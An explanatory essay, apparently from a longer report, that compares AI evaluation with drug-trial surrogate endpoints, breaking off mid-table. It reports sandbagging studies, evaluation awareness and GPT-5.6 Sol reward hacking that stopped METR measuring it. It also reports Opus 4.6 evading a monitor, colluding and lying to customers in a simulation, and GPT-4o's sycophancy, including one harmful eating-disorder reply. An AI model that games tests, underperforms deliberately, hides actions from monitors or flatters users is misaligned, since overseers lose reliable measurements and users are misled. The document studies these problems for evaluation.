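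Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) would be better evidence of a goal and a clear case of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Apollo found signs of it in Sonnet 4.5 when material given to the model hinted that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its knowledge, but the researchers had supplied that motive. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and it succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts. This measures how well the model can conceal something when told to, not whether it would do so otherwise.

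Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in its tests of Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities. Another model read 1,000 transcripts, and researchers reviewed the ones it flagged and found no explicit case. They then searched about 200 tasks for any on which later versions of the model scored clearly worse than earlier ones, as might happen if it had learned during training to hold back, and found eight. Three of the drops came from ordinary refusals, which lower a score without any intention to mislead. Two others, on tasks about weapons of mass destruction, remained unexplained, though a brief investigation suggested nothing sinister. In a separate experiment, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested did not raise its scores on questions about laboratory biology. The scores should have risen if the model had been holding back because it recognized a test.

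There is little evidence that Opus 4.6 sandbags, but Anthropic concedes that its checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions.

### Three time horizons for one model

A model can distort a test in the other direction by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring method to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. In June 2026, reward hacking prevented the research organization METR from measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

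METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks and estimates a "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer.

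METR could treat these attempts as failures, as successes or as missing data. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of similar length, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent, which would put the model's horizon at about the length of those tasks. METR's real results varied much more across the three treatments than in this example.

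| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and the resulting horizon of nearly seven working weeks is far longer than any task in the collection.

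Throwing out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The remaining attempts are also not a random sample. If the model tends to cheat when a task is too hard for it, discarding those attempts leaves attempts at tasks it found easier. Szczech and colleagues' analysis of kidney patients had the same problem when it compared only patients who had reached their haemoglobin targets.

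All three estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as an honest success. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different prompts might have produced different estimates.

METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own tests. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

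Models can reward hack without recognising that they are being tested. A programming agent can exploit a faulty check in a customer's software just as it can in a benchmark, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploited flaws in their tasks while very rarely mentioning a test. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. The fall in stated awareness between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is similarly hard to interpret, because Opus 4.6 might recognise tests just as often and only mention them less.

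### Which way the errors point

Like a drug surrogate, a test that a model responds to can err in either direction, and which direction depends on what the test is for.

| What the model does | Kind of test | Error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves better because it recognizes a test | Safety | Model looks too safe |
| Behaves worse because it takes the situation for a simulation | Safety | Model looks too dangerous |
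| Cheats without being caught | Capability | Score too high |
| Sandbags | Capability | Score too low |

A score that is too high misleads a customer who wants a good programmer. If a developer uses the score to decide when a model is capable enough to need safeguards, the error will, if anything, lead it to add them too early. Sandbagging is more dangerous for that developer because it lowers the score, so the safeguards would come too late or not at all. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure can have the same effect, even when the model isn't sandbagging.

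It is often unclear whether a model would behave as badly in real life as it does in a simulation. The company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do what it takes to maximize profits. The model achieved a record result, but it colluded with competitors on prices and lied to customers about refunds. It may have done so because the customers were not real or because of the instructions, or it might treat real customers the same way.

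When developers compare two models on the same test, this kind of bias cancels out only if both models recognize the test equally often. Suppose two models would each cause harm in ten of every 1,000 risky situations that they don't recognize as tests, and in none that they do. If the older one recognizes 15 per cent of tests and the newer one 45.5 per cent, as AISI found for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the older one will cause harm in 8.5 of every 1,000 test situations and the newer one in about 5.5. The newer model will look about a third safer, even though the two are equally dangerous in practice if neither ever mistakes real use for a test.

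Trial-level surrogacy fails here because the score changes without a change in the outcome. If newer models keep getting better at recognizing tests, the bias will probably grow with each generation.

### Unblinded patients and Volkswagen's diesels

The closest equivalent to evaluation awareness in a drug trial is a patient working out which treatment they are getting. Patients who believe they are taking the real drug may report less pain or fatigue, and doctors who know may treat them differently. Trials such as CAST therefore hide the treatment from both patients and doctors. Unblinding most distorts outcomes that depend on someone's opinion. It could easily have affected the slight reduction in fatigue that patients on darbepoetin reported in TREAT, but it could hardly have caused their extra strokes.

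In a drug trial, however, the product under test is the drug, not the patient. Patients in both groups also know that they are in a trial, so being observed affects both groups about equally, and the effect mostly cancels out when they are compared. The effect may differ between two AI models, in which case comparing them would not cancel it out.

A closer parallel comes from the car industry. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

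Two of the four claims are true of the Volkswagen car, which recognized the test and behaved differently as a result. It gave no sign that it had recognized the test, and the goal was that of the people who programmed it. A language model may learn the same behaviour by accident in training, without anyone writing an instruction for it, which makes the behaviour harder to find. Investigators could look for Volkswagen's detection routine in the software, but Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably tell from a model's activations whether it had recognized a test, even when they had trained it to signal this.

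More laboratory tests would have given Volkswagen's cars more good results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed them by fitting portable measuring equipment to several diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect signs of a test. The European Union began adding road tests to its approval procedure in 2017. A road test still covers only certain routes, temperatures and styles of driving, and it measures exhaust, not the illness that exhaust causes. But it removed the difference between testing and use that the software had relied on.

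### Tests built from real use

AI developers can try something similar by building tests from records of real use. Li and colleagues describe a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025. The developer takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. Because a real person wrote the request, the test contains fewer of the artificial details that can help a model recognize an invented scenario.

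The earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model, though. Li and colleagues deleted and regenerated up to nine messages from the end of each conversation, and the model that produced the original still affected how realistic the conversation seemed, no matter how many messages they replaced.

Anthropic reran 9,000 past requests from its own staff to Claude Code, its programming tool, on Opus 4.6 and looked for signs of sabotage. It found none. If its method would have caught every case, the true rate of sabotage on such requests is very probably below one in 3,000. But almost all of those requests must have been routine, so a model that would misbehave only when something important was at stake would have had few chances to do so. Invented scenarios supply the temptation but are less realistic.

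A rerun also differs from a road test because it stops at the model's reply. The original user has gone, so nobody responds to the new answer or acts on it. Watching a model in use avoids this problem. While Anthropic's staff were trying out early versions of Sonnet 4.5, an automatic monitor checked about 10 per cent of the model's actions in Claude Code. Very rarely, the model did something mildly insecure, such as pushing a change nobody had explicitly requested, and it did not try to hide this in the cases the monitor caught. This evidence is closer to a hard outcome than any test score, but it is available only once people are using the model.

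Test designers can also make invented scenarios more like ordinary work. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models would carry out a harmless-sounding request that the surroundings made dangerous, such as putting away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. In early versions, models often suspected a test when the danger came first, so Alt placed one or two routine tasks before it.

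The results show that a test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. In a chat about an imaginary robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the dangerous action in 2 per cent of cases. When it controlled a simulated robot arm, with the same information about the danger, it did so in 80 per cent. The three commercial models in the study showed no measurable increase. Even with a flawless test built from real chats, a developer could learn very little about how a model like DeepSeek would behave when connected to a robot.

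## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: evidence about a product that keeps changing

A test result applies only to the version of a model that was tested, and AI developers keep changing their models after release, often without changing the name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, but it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company withdrew it within days.

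### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update combines many small changes that staff first test separately. The April update included changes to how OpenAI used customer feedback, how the model remembered earlier conversations, and how recent its data was.

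In this kind of training, the model writes answers and several reward signals score them, for example on whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

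An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 30 per cent of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.62. Two teams each propose raising the share of feedback by ten percentage points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.68 to 0.66, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.70 to 0.65.

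### Good scores and a missing test

OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the update with those of users on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

An A/B test is an experiment on real users, so it avoids the artificial scenarios that models can recognize as tests. But OpenAI judged its A/B test of the update by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and it had just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. The test therefore measured much of the same surrogate that the training had optimized, and a larger test would only have confirmed that people liked the answers.

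Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk and were doing related research. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests, and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B results were good.

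Users soon ran into the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

### Days and years

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after it began.

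Harmful drugs can stay on sale for years. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in the United States in 1999, and the company withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. OpenAI can withdraw a model faster partly because it can replace the model on its own computers, without recalling anything from pharmacies. Flattery is also much easier to notice. A user can see it in a single answer, whereas a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis looks the same whether or not the painkiller caused it.

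The release was short, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If half of them used the update and it seriously harmed one in a million, it would have harmed 250 people. The real number is unknown, because OpenAI withdrew the update over what the model was writing and published no count of what happened to users afterwards. The model's writing was a better surrogate than thumbs-up ratings, but the company still had not measured a hard outcome.

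### The same name on two dates

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Outsiders who had tested GPT-4o a month earlier had no obvious reason to test it again.

Researchers had raised this problem two years earlier. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime; half were prime and half were not. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 usually left it out, and the average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to four.

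The first version of the study tested only primes and found a more dramatic fall in accuracy, from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, which was reported in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test on composites without small factors and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June. A test using only those composites would have made the June version look far better than the March one. The reply concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability.

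Both results can be correct. Chen and colleagues chose the composites in their revised test at random, and about 95 per cent of composites in that range have a factor below 30, which makes them fairly easy to recognize. The reply left those composites out. So GPT-4 could score well on the revised test in March without being able to identify primes reliably. But for a business that relied on the old behaviour, it made little difference whether the model had lost the ability or stopped using it.

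In a newer comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second AI model played the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Graders recorded harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

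In October 2025 the team tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface and compared the results with a mid-August run that used the same interface, model name and 14 openings. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

Each run had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The August results also came from an earlier project, so a difference in procedure could have contributed. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, which would be unlikely if the procedure had changed much. The researchers accessed the other model as `gpt-5-chat-latest`, a name that OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time.

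Kirgis and colleagues also found that the interface affected the results. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI provides the API version for studying the website's behaviour. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Evaluators therefore need to record how they accessed a model, as well as its name and the date.

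A test from August is a poor guide to October's model, but the team could still see an improvement in October because it had an earlier result to compare with. The team therefore goes too far in concluding that safety testing is practically useless when the product can change so much by the next day.

### An instrument for detecting drift

Comparing two versions is useful only if evaluators know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows a procedure that laboratory technicians use to check a scale, in which they weigh the same object twice and then weigh objects of known mass.

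Kaplan asked two models questions about three kinds of behaviour.

- Self-interest: whether the model declines resources or powers that its task does not require (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- Oversight: whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- Harmful requests: whether it refuses them (35 questions from HarmBench).

A separate model judged each answer. The score is the percentage of answers judged "aligned", meaning the tested model declined, accepted or refused as it should. Drift is the change in that percentage between two versions.

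To find out how much the score varies by chance, Kaplan had every version answer all the questions twice. In this null test, the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. On the self-interest questions, the two scores typically differed by about three percentage points. Across 40 versions and settings, the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. When the judge scored the same 600 answers again, it gave the same verdict 98.5 per cent of the time. Most of the noise therefore came from variation in the models' answers, so asking more questions would improve the measurement more than finding a better judge.

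Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Each version of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of further training. This comparison mattered because training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points when it answered without reasoning first.

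Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and users can switch this off. The table shows the drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, and the share of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% / 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% / 25% |
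| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% / 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% / 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% / 54% |

With reasoning on, the setting most evaluators would use, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers looked almost the same as the one trained on correct answers. But with reasoning off, its share of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower. Its internal activations had also shifted about 71 per cent as much as those of the model trained only on harmful answers.

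In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) were enough to hide most of the drift at the 75 per cent dose, cutting it from 21 points to five. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in under 2 per cent of cases, so concealed misaligned reasoning does not explain the drop. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples mainly changed how the model answers directly, because they contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training a chance to take effect. Part of the hiding may be a ceiling effect, since reasoning pushed every version's score towards 100 per cent, but that cannot account for most of a 30-point gap.

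An average over many behaviours can also hide drift. In a preliminary run of seven behaviours, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. OpenAI's generally good results in April 2025 may have hidden flattery in much the same way.

These experiments covered two small open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan induced the drift deliberately. They don't show how often a developer's ordinary updates cause drift, or whether reasoning would hide it as well in a much larger model. Kaplan used a single training run for most doses. The questions also looked like tests, and a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could defeat the method.

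The method can still help with ordinary updates, because a negative result rules out drift above a known size. With reasoning on, 30 questions could reliably detect a drift of about three points. With reasoning off, the smallest drift they could reliably detect was 6.5 points or more, and halving that would take four times as many questions. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

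### A new flu vaccine every year

Medicine has products that change regularly too. Influenza viruses evolve, so manufacturers update their vaccines almost every year. FDA's *Recommendations for the Strain Composition of Influenza Virus Vaccines* (2026) describes the evidence for replacing all three strains for the 2026–27 season. Laboratories had tracked which viruses were spreading and found that antibodies from vaccinated people recognized many of them poorly. Antibodies from ferrets infected with the proposed new strains generally recognized them better.

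Manufacturers then apply for a "strain change supplement" to their existing licence, without running a new trial to see whether the updated vaccine prevents illness. The maker of Flublok applied on 24 March 2025 and received approval 99 days later, on 1 July (FDA, 2025). A trial of each year's vaccine would finish after the flu season that vaccine was meant for, as experts explain in CIDRAP's *FDA official proposes ‘impossible’ standards for vaccine testing*.

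Not everyone is content to rely on antibody levels, which are a surrogate endpoint. Vinay Prasad, who wrote *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* with Kemp, later ran the FDA centre that regulates vaccines. According to BioCentury's *CBER director’s ‘Black Friday memo’ has broad implications for public health* (2025), he told staff in November 2025 that the agency would stop letting manufacturers rely on such measures for most vaccines and would revise the rules for annual flu vaccines. Four months later, the FDA still expected manufacturers to use strain change supplements, according to its briefing.

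The shortcut is reasonable because manufacturers make the vaccine the same way each year and change only the strains. Researchers also estimate how well each season's vaccine prevented illness, so they can find out if the antibody evidence was misleading. A new type of vaccine has to meet a higher standard. Shroff (2026), in *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*, reports that in a trial of adults aged 50 and over, mFlusiva was 26.6 per cent more effective than a standard-dose vaccine. For people aged 65 and over, the FDA still gave only accelerated approval and asked for further evidence.

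The April update of GPT-4o was less like a change of strain than it looked, because OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once and had no record of past updates showing that higher user ratings went with better outcomes for users. A narrower change, such as adding recent news to a model's data, might be closer to a new strain. Developers have to test the assumption that two updates belong to the same intervention class, even when both are called updates to GPT-4o.

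### Changed manufacturing

Makers of biological drugs, which come from living cells, also change how they produce them. Under a 2004 international guideline, the manufacturer then compares the product from before and after the change. The two must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must have good reason to think that any differences will not affect safety or effectiveness. If laboratory tests leave doubt, it may have to run studies in animals or patients.

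Eprex, a brand of the anaemia drug epoetin, shows how a small change to a drug can cause harm that is hard to detect. In 1998 its maker replaced a stabilizing ingredient in the version sold outside the United States. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own erythropoietin, and almost stopped producing red blood cells. Researchers suspected that the new ingredient had drawn chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the syringes. The reaction was so rare that a trial of ordinary size would probably have missed it, and doctors noticed it only because the illness was so unusual.

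Regulators sometimes limit how much a modified product may differ from the original. When companies adapted COVID-19 vaccines to new variants, the FDA's early guidance required immune response rates no more than 10 per cent below those of the original, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Sets Immunogenicity Bar High For Changes To COVID-19 Vaccines*. AI developers could set similar limits, but they would have to test every setting that customers can choose, including the cheap ones that skip reasoning. Kaplan's model with the 75 per cent dose would easily have met a five-point limit when reasoning was on, because it stayed within three points of its comparison model.

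### Rules for modified models

The FDA has a system for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

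1. a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner
2. a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks fixed in advance
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided they pass the tests. Any other significant change needs a new application. ChatGPT is not a medical device, so none of this applied to GPT-4o. The required assessment of how changes interact might have helped OpenAI, because its changes caused problems in combination. But a plan that set no limit on flattery would still have allowed the April update.

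The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's serious risks and to update the report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

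California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The biggest companies must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but the biggest companies must explain in their published safety policies how they decide whether a change counts as one.

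Both sets of rules focus on extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Neither would clearly have required OpenAI to reassess GPT-4o before the April update. Both also let the developer make the first judgement about whether a change matters. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, but has since concluded that no launch is small.

### What speed takes away and what it offers

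Frequent updates make it difficult to measure slow harms. If OpenAI made five major updates a year, a trial that followed ChatGPT users for ten months, the average follow-up in CAST, would span about four updates. If some users became isolated or lost touch with reality during that time, researchers could compare them with people who had not used ChatGPT, but could not easily tell which version was responsible. The April update was available for less than a week, which is too short for most such harms to develop or for anyone to measure them.

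Quick correction works best for problems that appear quickly and that people can recognize. The developer also needs to keep the old version ready and be willing to use it, and that version may have its own problems. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o removed a bad update but did not end ChatGPT's flattery. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues still found almost one instance of flattery per answer from ChatGPT-5 on the website, even though that model showed only a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o.

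Frequent updates also let developers compare many similar products. Every update changes some test scores and may change what happens to users. A developer that recorded both could learn within a few years which scores predict effects on users.

Simple before-and-after comparisons would be unreliable because users and events change at the same time as the model. Complaints might rise after a September update just because students have returned to school. A developer can avoid this by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a while, as OpenAI's A/B tests already do on a small scale. Those tests would have to run longer and measure more than whether people liked the answers. They would also delay improvements for some users, and a slow harm might still not appear before the developer wants to release the next update.

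## AdvBench and what running a test again can show

A randomized test on users takes as long as the effects take to appear. Most AI evaluations don't involve users, so a developer can repeat one the next day. This gives AI an advantage over medicine for simple tests. But tests that resemble real work have become expensive, and repeating a test would correct only some of the errors in its score, even if it were free.

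### What a trial and a test cost

The FDA bases its approvals mainly on pivotal trials, which are designed to show whether a drug works. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for each. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found published medians for a late-stage trial ranging from $19 million to $200 million. The largest trials cost even more, and *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* describes one with over 14,000 diabetic patients that cost nearly $250 million.

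The pivotal trials behind approvals from 2015 to 2017 had a median of 467 patients and ran for a median of 24 weeks, according to *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020). The 24 weeks do not include the time needed to recruit patients and analyse the results.

The AI figures in the table come from three sources. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives costs for GPQA-Diamond, and *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 costs for three leading models on SWE-bench Verified. The last two rows come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

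| Test | Cost of one run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal drug trial | $30 million to $150 million | Median of 24 weeks, plus recruitment and analysis |
| GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions | About $0.08 (median for models with the best score for their price) | Hours at most |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming problems | $715 to $935 | Hours, if the problems run in parallel |
| PaperBench, replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 | 12 hours per paper |
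| RE-Bench, seven research-engineering tasks | $140 to $840 in computing, plus human experts for comparison | Up to 8 hours per task |

The cheapest pivotal trial in the table costs as much as about 32,000 runs of SWE-bench Verified. This comparison is too favourable to AI, because in a pivotal trial researchers give the product to patients and watch what happens to them. The main endpoint was a surrogate in 59 per cent of the trials from 2015 to 2017, but even those trials could reveal that patients were dying. A benchmark run is closer to a laboratory test on a blood sample, which is also cheap to repeat.

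Agents cost more to test than models that only answer questions, because they take many steps per task and each step requires another call to the model. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. They cut the time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. They ran each combination of model and software only once, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000.

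Other evaluators also save money by not repeating tests. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ran each model once, following the earlier benchmark OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that OSWorld used single runs partly because a run could cost thousands of dollars and partly because scores should vary little between runs when there are more than 300 tasks.

Human experts add a cost that faster computers cannot reduce. RE-Bench's comparison group made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost up to about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Evaluators can reuse these results for later models, but they must pay again whenever a test requires people to use the model, as in Bean and colleagues' trial of medical advice. They also need new volunteers, because someone who has already worked through a case can't come to it fresh.

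### The rising price of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues combined model prices with records of how much text each model read and wrote on three benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running a benchmark on the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Both can happen at once. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much.

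The upper figure can't hold for long, since a $1,000 run would cost nearly $6 million after three years. The range is also based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all models, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant. But safety evaluators usually want to test the newest and most capable model, so they face the rising price. The falling price doesn't help them much with older models either, because it comes mainly from new models that reach an old score more cheaply, and companies seldom change the price of an existing model.

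Agents can be tested for less money. Shi and colleagues stop an agent as soon as a program trained on earlier agents' attempts predicts success or failure with enough confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut 26 per cent of the steps and changed an agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. This removes 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and leaves the ranking of agents mostly unchanged, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish between agents.

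Both methods suit rankings better than safety tests. A request that almost every model handles safely has little effect on a ranking, but a failure on it may be what a safety evaluator is looking for. And an evaluator who stops an agent at step 20 will miss anything dangerous it might have done at step 40.

### What repetition buys

Drug regulators have long used repeated trials to guard against luck. Prasad and Makary calculate that a drug with no effect has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in both of two trials. But in February 2026 they announced that the FDA would by default require only one pivotal trial, together with other supporting evidence, partly to reduce costs. An AI developer, by contrast, can often repeat a test ten times in an evening.

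Repeated runs can also show how consistent a model is. Hugging Face cites results from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, on which an agent solved 60 per cent of tasks in a single run but only 25 per cent in all eight of eight runs. If each attempt had had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the agent would have solved fewer than 2 per cent of tasks all eight times. It must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, which a single run can't reveal.

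Evaluators can give two models the same tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, runs each of ten models through the same 47 simulated situations three times. For Claude Opus 5, those 141 runs cost about $770. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) likewise compares the accuracy of programming agents on matching tasks, using 58,197 records from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard.

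Suppose two models attempt the same 500 problems. Both solve 310 of them, only model A solves another 40, only model B solves another 20, and neither solves the remaining 130. A scores 70 per cent and B scores 66. If the models had attempted different sets of 500 problems, the four-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Because they attempted the same problems, the 440 that both solved or both failed don't contribute to the gap. Its standard error falls to about 1.5 points, which makes the gap fairly convincing. To get the same precision from separate sets, each model would need to attempt more than 1,800 problems.

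A developer can also rerun a model from the same starting point with one thing changed. Suppose an evaluator restores the same model, files and conversation 200 times, and in half the runs adds a sentence saying that nobody will check the work. If the agent takes a forbidden shortcut in four of the 100 runs without the sentence and 16 of the 100 with it, the sentence very probably caused the increase, because the runs could otherwise differ only in the model's random choices.

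Medicine has no equivalent to rerunning a test on an unchanged model. In a crossover trial, patients take one drug and then another, but by the time they take the second, they are older and may still feel the effects of the first. The design also can't be used when the outcome is death. After CAST, nobody could say which of the 63 patients who died on encainide or flecainide would have survived on placebo.

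### New answers to old questions

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating the test averages out that variation, but doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. If *B* is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions, and *W* is the average variance between its answers to the same question, then *k* attempts at each of *n* questions give an average score with a standard error of √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)), so increasing *k* shrinks only the second term.

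Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of correctly answering each question in one half of all possible questions, and a 30 per cent chance for each question in the other half. Its true score is 60 per cent, *B* is 0.09 and *W* is 0.15.

| Questions | Attempts at each | Total answers | Standard error |
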